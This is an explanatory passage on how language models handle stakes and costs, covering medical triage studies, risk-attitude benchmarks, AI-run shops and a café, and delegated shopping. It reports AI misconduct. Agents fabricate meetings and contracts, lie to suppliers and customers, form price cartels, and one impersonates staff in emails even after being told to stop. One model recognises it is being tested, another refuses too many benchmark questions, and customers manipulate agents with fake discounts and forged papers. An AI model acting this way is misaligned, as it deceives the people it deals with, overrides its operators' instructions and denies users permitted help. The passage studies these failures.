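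The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Suppose another evening of searching costs the parent $30, and the parent puts the harm from buying a bicycle with bad brakes at $270. A miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, so the threshold is 30/(30 + 270), or 10%. At a 5% chance of a fault, buying has an expected cost of $13.50 and walking away $28.50, so the parent should buy. At 20%, the figures are $54 and $24, so the parent should keep looking. For a worn saddle that costs only $10 to replace, the threshold is 30/(30 + 10), or 75%.

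A model that advises against a bicycle only when a fault is more likely than not treats rejecting a sound bicycle as being as bad as accepting a faulty one, whether or not anyone intended that.

### Costs implied by choices

The same formula works backwards. Suppose a model puts the chance of a fault at 5%, 15%, 30% and 60% for four bicycles and advises against the last two. Its threshold lies somewhere between 15% and 30%. Since

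cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − threshold) / threshold

the model is acting as though a miss were between 2.3 and 5.7 times as costly as a false alarm. This describes its behaviour only. A model need not care about either mistake for its choices to imply a cost for each.

Choices rarely switch cleanly at a threshold, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fitted a statistical model in which an option becomes more likely as its expected cost falls. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. Each language model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

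The fitted costs accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. When the researchers asked the models what costs they would use, the stated costs accounted for only 24% to 60%. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match those decisions. But with three options, guessing would match about a third of decisions, so the least accurate stated costs did worse than chance. Models often claimed to put more weight on missed illnesses than their choices implied.

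The models' priorities also shifted when the prompt included a probability. They deferred less often, even if the probability was their own earlier estimate. Giving an agent sample decisions is therefore a better way to learn how cautious it will be than asking it.

### Emergency triage

In 2026 Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, failed to send more than half of clear emergencies to hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues reused that study's cases in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) to test whether such failures come from poor medical knowledge or from how heavily a model weighs each kind of mistake. The main test had 576 short patient descriptions, 64 of them emergencies. Models first estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care, then, in a separate conversation, decided whether the patient should seek it.

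The models ranked the patients very well. The four that the study compares most closely, all using a high reasoning setting, gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time.

Their decisions differed much more. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients. The newer GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models caught 94% to 100% and wrongly referred 12% to 28%. Which record is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. ChatGPT Health's rates amount to about 33 misses and 51 false alarms. A model that caught every emergency but wrongly referred 28% of the others would have no misses and 143 false alarms. If both mistakes are equally bad, ChatGPT Health does better, with 84 mistakes against 143. If a miss is five times as bad, ChatGPT Health's weighted total rises to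 216 and the more cautious model does better.

On a larger set of 1,248 cases, the models' implied preference for safety ranged from moderate to strong. Its strength was arbitrary from a user's point of view, because it changed with the model and its reasoning setting, which have nothing to do with how bad a missed emergency is.

Yamin and colleagues then stated in the prompt how bad a miss was compared with a false alarm. They used seven ratios, from a miss being 100 times as bad as a false alarm to the reverse, and calculated the ratio each model was actually using from its new decisions.

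- The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range when they could reason first. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly moved without reasoning.
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes.

GPT-5-mini is reportedly the model behind the version of ChatGPT Health that failed. When it used reasoning and was told that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without sending more people to hospital unnecessarily. A change in priorities alone would usually add some false alarms. The researchers also found that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The service may therefore have had the wrong priorities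 and also applied them inconsistently, but nobody outside OpenAI can check because that version is no longer available.

The prompt printed in the paper assigns a number to each mistake and tells the model to minimise expected cost, although the paper describes these instructions as ordinary language. A parent who writes "safety matters most" gives a model much less information, and the study did not test instructions that vague.

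A model that follows the stated costs can still make the wrong decision if its probabilities are wrong, and most of these models were poorly calibrated. If a model estimates a 5% risk when the true rate is 15%, a threshold of 10% leads to the wrong decision. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could try different thresholds on cases its doctors have already reviewed and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works as long as the model ranks patients well, even if its percentages are wrong.

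### When choices contradict probabilities

Small models that a hospital or shop can run on its own computers have more basic trouble. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, the largest with 12 billion weights, on 200 cases from 20 datasets. One case describes a student who failed every course in the first two semesters. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 9%. Other versions of the case present equivalent choices as insurance, a bet or a guaranteed payment.

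When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. For example, a model might put the risk at 60% and decline to help, even though 60% was far above the threshold for helping. Model size made little difference. Reasoning reduced this rate to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the smaller ones still contradicted their stated probabilities in 15% to 50% of cases.

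The probabilities also shifted by roughly 10 to 27 percentage points, after allowing for chance variation, when costs appeared in the prompt. They should not have changed, because the evidence was the same. This error counts the stakes twice, once in the probability and again in the threshold for acting on it. Suppose a parent raises the estimated chance of a bicycle's brake fault from 5% to 15% because a failure would be terrible. If the parent then applies a 10% threshold that already reflects how terrible a failure would be, they will reject a bicycle worth buying.

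In half of a second set of cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as how many minutes the support takes. The models had to name any missing cost or say that nothing was missing. Without reasoning, they were right 11% to 43% of the time, below the 50% they would have scored by always answering that nothing was missing. Reasoning or a worked example helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87%.

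Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on its own probabilities, paired with the decisions those probabilities implied. They never told it what had really happened to the student. Five of the six models learned to identify missing costs at least 93% of the time. With training in reasoning, three of them contradicted their own probabilities in fewer than 2% of decisions when the choice took a familiar form.

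The training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. On kinds of payoff not seen in training, models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves 16% to 43% of the time, and three models trained to reason did worse than before training. The models seem to have learned a method that depends partly on the form of the question. Using one trained model to check for missing costs and another to make the decision worked better than asking one model to do both. These pairs got 88% to 99% of cases right for five of the six base models.

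### Whether to check first

A buyer who is unsure can often look more closely before deciding. If the parent would otherwise buy the bicycle, a reliable brake inspection is worth

probability of a fault × cost of a miss

or $13.50 at a 5% chance of a fault and $2.70 at 1%. Neither number is enough by itself. A terrible fault that almost never happens may not justify a $10 inspection, and neither does a likely fault that costs a dollar to fix.

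In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested whether models check before they act. In each scenario, a model was about to launch a system, for example in healthcare or fraud detection, and could inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. The prompt varied the cost of checking, the probability of finding a problem and the problem's severity, which ranged from a mislabelled setting that affected nobody to errors that fell more heavily on a protected group. The table shows how often each model checked.

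| Model | Negligible problem | Serious problem | 10% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | nearly always | 60% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | nearly always | nearly always | nearly always |

Severity had a far larger effect than probability, partly because of the design, so the difference is weaker evidence of neglect of probability than it looks. The probability of a problem hardly matters if the problem would affect nobody. If the problem would certainly make the launch fail, a check is worth 150 × p points, where p is the problem's probability. A check that costs 30 points is then wasteful at a 10% chance, where it is worth 15 points, and well worth it at 70%, where it is worth 105.

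Suppose that the two more serious kinds of problem always make a launch fail and the two milder kinds never do. A model that maximised its expected score, and accepted free checks, would check 25 percentage points more often when the probability of a problem was 70% than when it was 10%. It would check at least 50 points more often for a serious problem than for a negligible one. The real models also responded to probability, but somewhat less than this ideal model would.

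Other results are harder to excuse. o3 checked slightly less often at a 70% chance than at 40%. Tafveez also took cases where a model had skipped the check and changed one detail at a time. When the prompt said that a named report might exist, rather than scattered background records, the models switched to checking in 48% to 80% of the selected cases, even though the change gave them no new information about the risk. The models often didn't mention this change in their explanations, nearly all of which used the language of expected value. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned a higher probability in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of those cases.

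People sometimes avoid information that would oblige them to act, and Tafveez looked for the same tendency in models. In a set of 50 scenarios, all four models always checked when checking was free and carried no obligations. Requiring models to fix whatever they found lowered o3's rate to 86%, and adding the risk of a delayed or cancelled launch lowered it to 40%. A charge of 60 points lowered every model's rate, to between 18% and 72%. The models therefore declined to check mostly to avoid losing points, and the duty to act on what they found mattered much less.

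### Attitudes that change with the sum

In the threshold formula, a cost of $200 is twice as bad as a cost of $100. People often don't weigh costs this way, especially with large sums. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured how models weigh sums by offering them a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, and finding the sure amount at which the model switched.

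Claude Sonnet 5 accepted about $9 for certain instead of a gamble paying $5 or $15, worth $10 on average. When the gamble paid $5 million or $15 million, it accepted about $7.6 million, giving up 24% of the average payoff to avoid the risk. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from giving up about 5% to about 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from nothing to about 8%. Two smaller open models accepted amounts close to the average payoff at every size of gamble.

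The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people playing for real money also become more cautious as the sums grow. The models may have learned this from human writing, or post-training may have made them careful with large amounts. The caution can be reasonable. A family gains less from its second $5 million than from its first, so a sure $7.6 million may suit it well. But an investment fund that makes many such bets would lose a lot of money by being this cautious. A trial with small sums could mislead either one, since a model that looks risk-neutral with $10 may be cautious with $10 million.

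Newer models mostly come closer to choosing by the average payoff, and their answers depend less on wording. According to Mikaelson and colleagues, older models could usually calculate the average too, but were more likely to set it aside because of the story. GPT-4o ignored the story altogether in 35% of the answers where it chose the higher average, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. Choosing by the average alone is consistent, but it may leave out something the owner cares about.

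Opus 5, by contrast, was strongly cautious in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one scenario, it chose the safer of two funds for schoolteachers' pensions, although it had calculated that the other would return more on average, because retired teachers could not make up a shortfall. Its choices also varied more with wording and format than those of the other three frontier models compared, although the paper's text calls it the most stable. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the choices together or one at a time. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused too many questions to allow a full analysis. In one scenario, it refused 89% of requests that described the gamble first and 1% of those that described the safe option first.

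Some models chose differently depending on who received the money. Kimi K3 settled for 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol's choices did not differ. People are also often more cautious when choosing for others. All of these gambles had even odds, so they don't show how the same models treat a 1% chance of disaster, which is closer to the brakes problem.

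### Rules that stakes should not change

Some rules apply even when the stakes are low. For example, a doctor has a duty to tell a patient about an error even if it did little harm. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) takes rules like this from professional codes in medicine, law, finance and national security, and applies each one in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios. On average, the twelve models tested scored 93.7% for following the rule when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low.

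Some very large failures don't show in the average. On honesty in medicine, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes, because it often withheld information that seemed minor. On medical confidentiality, where the rule was to keep the secret whatever the stakes, ten of the twelve models did worse at high stakes. Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30%. Both results are consistent with models disclosing more as the possible harm grows. That might well be the right choice if the decision depended on weighing expected harms, but here the rule already determined what to do. Similarly, if a parent tells an agent to ask before every payment, the agent should ask about a $5 bell as well as a $90 bicycle.

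No professionals checked the scenarios, and the three models that judged the answers were among the twelve tested. The overall gap between high and low stakes ranged from 9 to 11 points across the three judges, so it probably doesn't depend on one judge's quirks.

### Recognising stakes and acting on them

A model that handles stakes badly may fail to represent them, or may represent them but not use them properly. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked inside four older open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, to distinguish between these two failures. The models read descriptions of 768 patients and classified each one's risk of diabetes as high or low. The prompt stated how many times worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

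The decision depends on the patient's risk and on which mistake the prompt described as worse, and linear probes could recover both from the hidden states. The risk probe ranked patients about as well as standard statistical methods do. In the early layers the other probe may only have detected the prompt's wording, but the information was still present in later layers, where the decision formed.

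The decisions were much less orderly. Raising the relative cost of a miss from 2 to 20 should push a model towards "high", and raising the relative cost of a false alarm should push it towards "low". Liu and colleagues tried three wordings with each model. Of the 12 combinations, only the two larger models with the original wording passed both tests. Both models failed when the prompt said that missing a patient was "20 times as costly" instead of saying that the cost of a false negative was 20 times the cost of a false positive. In most combinations, raising either cost pushed the answer mainly in the same direction.

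The researchers did not edit the hidden states, so they haven't shown where the process fails. The models also had to answer in one word without reasoning, a setting where small models did badly in the triage study too. Still, the result is fairly direct evidence that a model can contain information about risk and cost without combining the two correctly.

Newer models also usually recognise the stakes that a prompt describes, since their choices change when a problem becomes more serious or a sum becomes larger. They more often fail to turn those stakes into a consistent policy, because the same costs can lead to different decisions when the wording, format or model changes. Small models that overlook a missing cost are failing to recognise the stakes, but training fixed most of these failures. Frontier models come closest to a consistent policy when they reason first and receive explicit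 costs. In the bicycle errand, the parent would still need to give them the $30 and $270 figures.

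## Running a shop, a vending machine and a café

A shopkeeper has to know what goods cost, guess what customers will buy, weigh the risk of unsold stock, and remember what arrived days earlier. Most of the tests so far examined one of these abilities at a time. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, instead puts a language model in charge of a whole business for weeks, months or a simulated year. The profit or loss is easy to measure, but it is harder to find out which step went wrong.

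### A fridge in an office

One of the first of these businesses was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025. The staff called the agent Claudius. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email suppliers, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for its context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

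Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. But the shop lost money, partly for surprisingly basic reasons.

A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions, passing up a profit of about $85.

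Another employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and colleagues started ordering metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. One large purchase of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

It also raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free.

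Customers persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and said it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. A discount of that size can easily turn a profit into a loss. If a drink costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3.00, a 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25, and the shop loses 15 cents on every sale.

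Claudius also sometimes made things up. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It later invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee and then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon family's home address in *The Simpsons*. Anthropic does not know what triggered this episode, which ended after about a day.

### Checklists and a chief executive

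In a second phase, later in 2025, the partners changed many things at once. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on that phase, lists newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5), revised instructions and better tools. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could also compare prices in a web browser, keep records of customers and orders, set itself reminders, and collect payment before ordering, though a human still had to make each purchase.

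Business improved a good deal. Claudius reliably found goods and priced them above cost, weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes to be a simple procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before replying to a customer's request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

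The partners also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Cash set sales targets and banned prices with a margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and credits give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. Cash approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash's management. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, did better, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

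An employee then proposed a contract for onions. Cash responded enthusiastically and suggested fixing the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of the suppliers' range of $0.50 to $0.80. If the market price in January was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. Another employee had to tell the agents that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Even if it had been legal, the deal would have been poor business. The shop would lose $60 if the price was $0.80 and gain $60 if it was $0.50, so it would take on risk for no expected profit, although its chief executive had just demanded margins of 50%.

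Claudius could also still be gullible about people. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir had become the real chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

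Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both versions, to see how they would cope with customers trying to exploit them. The first version gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 the reporters persuaded it to buy as marketing. The second version, with Cash in charge, lasted longer, but the agents made everything free again after a reporter produced forged board papers suspending the chief executive's authority.

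### A simulated year

A real shop runs only once, so nobody can tell how much of its result was luck. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation that every model can play under the same rules. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, for which it pays a daily fee of $2. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, moves it from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

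The score is the bank balance after 365 days, averaged over five runs. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so an agent has many chances to forget an order or drift from its plan.

In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of about $5,500. Andon Labs found that its expectations of wholesalers were accurate and that it kept negotiating or looking for other suppliers until it got a reasonable offer, while other models sometimes gave up and paid too much. Stored knowledge of prices helps here even if it is approximate. An agent that expects to pay around 50 cents for a can of cola has reason to keep looking when a supplier asks for $2.

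By September 2026 the best average was nearly three times as high. The table shows selected results, and its last column compares each with $63,000. The research group Epoch AI reports that this is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn in a year.

| Model | Average final balance | Listed margin | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | 25% |
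| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ± $1,346 | 12% |

The human figure is a calculation based on earning about $206 a day for 302 days. It assumes a strategy that works well for most of the year, and an ordinary person who tried the simulation might earn far less. Still, the best model has a lot of room to improve. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. It will probably take less time, since GPT-6 Astra alone raised the record by more than the trend would in five months.

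Newer models do not always earn more. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk on these trials, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both earned less than the older Opus 4.7. To explain Opus 4.8's result, he pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that it had removed a part of post-training meant to teach business skills. Nobody has tested that explanation by putting the training back. If it is right, part of a high score comes from practice at business tasks, and a model could have that practice without being good at other judgements about money.

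In the newest result, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a November post by Andon Labs. The model recognised that it was in a test and recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a basic level of sales. It flagged bankrupt suppliers as possible traps and customer complaints as possible test questions. This was partly right, since the published rules do mention dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. But it also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Small orders limit the loss if a supplier disappears, but they reduce the margin on everything else. An agent can therefore have an unusually accurate model of its environment and still run a mediocre business.

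A high balance isn't a sign of good judgement in general either. Petersson reported that agents often formed price cartels in a competitive version, where several of them run machines at the same location. Agents also lied to suppliers about rival offers and to customers about refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes one competition in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

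### Eggs without a stove

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and hired people to make the coffee and sandwiches. It also ordered the supplies and sent the staff instructions over Slack.

Simon Willison's blog post *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf, where customers could see purchases such as 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk.

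Mona took up the time of people outside the café. It sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its orders. It also applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and included a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back. Willison considers it unethical to take up strangers' time this way. None of that time appears in the café's accounts. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an employee's name, because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After its operators told it to stop, it did the same with another colleague's name.

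Business was good at first. Between 50 and 80 customers came each day, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, and PYMNTS puts sales in the first two weeks at 44,000 kronor (roughly $4,100). In May, AP (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700 and less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending had gone on setting up the café. By the time Gemini stopped running the café, around the start of June, it had spent about $15,000 with suppliers and made $9,000 in sales, according to Petersson's figures.

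Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that in June a screen on the café wall showed 18,486 kronor left of the original 300,000 (about $28,000, more than AP reported). Mona did better than the loss of about $26,000 suggests. Supplies cost only about $6,000 more than sales brought in, and the rest of the loss presumably came from fixed and set-up costs that any manager would have faced.

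By then Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, partly because Gemini was easy to fool. When a customer wrote that they had a 99% discount, Gemini replied with instructions for getting the barista to apply it. GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate, but it also refused to give a free item to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers. Petersson thought that offer was probably worth taking, though nobody knows how many of the followers would have come.

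The new manager paid attention to detail but still got the stock wrong. It asked the barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, why customers at one table had not bought cinnamon buns and whether anyone had suggested them. When the reporter visited, the café had no buns because the manager had not ordered any, and most of the rest of the menu was also unavailable.

Andon Labs also asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours. It analysed past sales and concluded that the current hours were best, because the café had no sales outside them. But the café had never been open outside those hours. Past sales under one schedule aren't enough to predict sales under another. For that, the agent needed a model of its customers, or it could have opened an hour earlier for a week and counted the sales.

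Cumulative profit before fixed costs rose slightly in the first weeks under GPT-5.5, but the two periods are hard to compare because Gemini had managed the opening, when newspaper coverage brought in curious visitors. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the tokens Mona used cost at least as much as the café took in.

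A shop that Claude runs for Andon Labs in San Francisco has the same problem. Between March and late June 2026, it took $17,194 from 512 sales and its tokens cost $15,744. The average sale was $34 and used about $31 of computing, before the shop had paid for any goods, rent or wages. A human manager's salary would probably have cost more over the same period. But unlike a manager on a salary, an agent costs more the longer it thinks, even about minor decisions, so it needs some sense of which decisions are worth the tokens.

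### Why the businesses lost money

Marcus attributes the first shop's losses to the lack of a world model, in this case a model of how a shop makes a profit. Anthropic mostly blames weak tools and training that made Claude too eager to help. According to Futurism, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told reporters that Mona ordered badly because it had lost its memory of earlier orders. Customers in both places also tried to trick the agent. These explanations predict different mistakes, so the individual cases are more useful than the totals for telling them apart.

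The Irn-Bru offer fits Marcus's reading best. The customer wanted to pay, so an agent that was too eager to please would have accepted. The offer was in the message Claudius was answering, so forgetting doesn't explain the failure, and Claudius had a search tool that could have found the $15 price. Perhaps it treated the $100 as a joke, since its customers joked a lot, but it could have requested payment first in case the offer was serious. Claudius could surely have subtracted 15 from 100, but it didn't recognise that the offer called for this, and it replied as a polite customer service department would.

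The evidence from the metal cubes is more mixed. A shopkeeper who understood profit would have looked up the cost before naming a price, which again supports Marcus. But in phase two, when the cost was always displayed and a procedure forced Claudius to check it, Claudius generally kept its prices above cost. It evidently could relate cost and price to profit once it could see both. "No model of profit" is therefore too strong a description of the later models. Both phases fit the weaker claim that the agent did not use what it knew unless something prompted it to.

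The agents seem to have given discounts mainly because they were trained to please. Forgetting may have contributed, because the plan to abolish discounts could have dropped out of the context window, and Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial problems in phase one. But forgetting would not explain why Seymour Cash kept approving refunds and credits while repeating its own rules about margins, or why the agents switched to forms of generosity that cost more per sale when the rules discouraged one form.

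Lost memory explains many of the mistakes at the café. Grzelczak and a colleague described an agent that failed to tell the staff about a booking for 150 people and forgot holiday requests. The café received too much bread or none, as one would expect if the agent could not see its last order. Mona also gave up a chess game against Grzelczak after a few moves because it had lost track of the pieces. A stock list that the agent must read before each order should prevent many of these mistakes, just as a written record of offers would help a buyer on the bicycle errand.

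Forgetting past orders probably doesn't explain the 120 eggs, because Mona bought them in the first week, when it had few orders to forget. It then suggested cooking them in an oven that would have made them explode. The canned tomatoes show partial understanding, since they solve the problem of spoilage but don't suit a fresh sandwich. In June, Mona booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no code and nowhere to leave the boxes. In each case, it failed to predict what would happen in the café's kitchen or at its door. Some of these mistakes may come from missing information rather than bad prediction, because an agent with no body learns about a kitchen only from what people tell it. But Mona could have asked whether the café had a stove before buying the eggs.

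An older result is also evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. The Decoder reports that agents in the original Vending-Bench typically came to believe something false about their situation, for example that an order had arrived, and then got stuck in loops or gave up. This happened regardless of the size of the context window. Those models are now well out of date, but the finding suggests that a larger context window does not by itself keep a record accurate.

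Manipulation caused some spectacular losses, but probably not most of the ordinary ones. At the Journal, it emptied the vending machine. At the café, a few customers with invented discounts could hardly explain a $6,000 gap between supply costs and sales, and a model that was much harder to fool still ran out of buns. Manipulation also relies on the agents' other weaknesses. The forged board papers succeeded because the agents had no independent way to check them, or did not think to use one, and an agent trained to be agreeable is less likely to ask for proof.

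Project Vend can't show how much each remedy contributed, because the models, tools, instructions and procedures all changed during phase two. The staff also grew tired of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent hadn't changed. Anthropic's view that procedures were among the most effective changes is an informed judgement by people who watched the shop, not an experimental result. Anthropic also sells the models, so it has an interest in concluding that better tools will fix them.

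The simulation separates the effect of better models from that of better tools more cleanly. All the models on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard work under the same rules, so better tools cannot explain why GPT-6 Astra earned nearly three times as much as Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model must be better at something, perhaps finding good prices, keeping track of its orders or using business skills it practised in training. Together with phase two, this supports the view that both better tools and better models reduce losses. It gives little support to the idea that language models cannot represent profit at all. The simulation doesn't show that the newer models would have asked about the stove, because it has no kitchen and its designers decided in advance which kinds of thing could go wrong.

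Andon Labs has started using a method that could separate the explanations. It copies the full history of a real business up to a chosen moment, then simulates what happens next, as many times as needed and with different models. The company first tried this on one of its AI-run radio stations, where Gemini had agreed to play a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Gemini sometimes played the song even after noting its history and the need for care in its reasoning.

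The same test could be run on the offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru. If a current model accepts the offer with the original tools, the old model was the problem. If the old model accepts only when it is shown the $15 cost, it lacked information or the habit of looking for it. If the old model turns down the offer even when shown the cost, Marcus's reading of that mistake would be hard to reject.

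## When to delegate spending and other costly decisions

Many people now let an AI agent shop for them. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. Six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of them use it every day, most often for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200.

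OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in late September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened them to people paying $20, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Nearly 100 million people were paying for it by the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

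Dots can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in the United States on November 13. The wallet replaces the user's card details with a payment token. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to hand over more of this process in time.

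### The delegation calculation

Delegating a task pays when the time it saves is worth more than the expected cost of mistakes plus the cost of checking:

average gain = S − p(1 − c)C − K

Here S is the value of the time saved minus the cost of the agent, and p is the chance of an error. A check costs K and catches a share c of the errors, and each error that gets through costs C.

Suppose an agent saves $10 on a purchase, gets it wrong 5% of the time, and costs the user $300 when it does. Without a check, the average gain is 10 − 0.05 × 300, which is a loss of $5. A $2 check that catches four errors in five lowers the error rate to 1%, and the result becomes 10 − 3 − 2, a gain of $5. (The gain is about 40 cents smaller if the user has to redo the purchase by hand after catching an error.)

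Without the check, this agent is worth using only if it errs less than 3.3% of the time. The check raises that limit to 13%, but it costs more than it saves if the agent errs less than about 0.8% of the time. At a 5% error rate, delegating loses money if the check catches fewer than 47% of the errors.

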